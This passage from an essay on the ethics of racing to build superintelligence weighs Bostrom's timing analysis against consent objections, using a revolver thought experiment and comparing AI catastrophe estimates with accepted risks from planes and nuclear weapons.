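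Bostrom's more complicated models take into account that waiting may make AI safer. In many of them, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready, so he does not conclude that companies should launch as soon as they can. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

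Surgeons normally need the patient's permission, even when the odds favour operating. Suppose five of the six chambers in the housemate's revolver hold a dart that would stop the sleeper from ageing, and the sixth holds a bullet. If we accept Bostrom's figures, pulling the trigger raises her life expectancy from 40 years to almost 1,170. She might be delighted to wake up cured, but she could still say that her housemate should have woken her and asked. She might have preferred to wait for a safer revolver, or to live an ordinary life with no chance of being shot that night. The favourable odds make the housemate's act much less callous, but she would still have this complaint.

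The surgery analogy works better for people who cannot decide for themselves. Parents have to decide what is best for a baby, and they might reasonably accept good odds of a very long life for it. But a healthy baby also has time to wait. Bostrom recognizes that the old and the sick have more reason to want superintelligence soon than the young and healthy do. Someone deciding for the whole world faces this conflict of interests, unlike a surgeon with one patient.

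That conflict also helps the defenders of AI. A sleeper who refuses the dart gives up only her own cure, but if she could veto superintelligence, she would also be refusing it for a dying neighbour who wants to take the chance. The neighbour could fairly ask why her caution should count for more than his life. So it can't be right to give everyone at risk a veto, even if everyone is owed a justification.

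Defenders can add that people already accept many risks they did not choose, such as those from cars and aircraft, but these risks are far smaller than those estimated for AI. Axios writes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1 percent a year. That is about ten thousand times the limit that American officials set for the risk of a nuclear weapon detonating by accident, which would kill far fewer people.

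Ordinary risks therefore do little to justify a danger of this size, so the defence has to rest on the benefits. If the benefits are as large as Bostrom thinks, and nobody could get them more safely by waiting, the developers may have a justification that even someone who has never heard of AI ought to accept. But the companies have a financial interest in concluding that the risk is worth taking, which is a good reason for someone else to decide. No existing government, however, represents everyone who would bear the risk.
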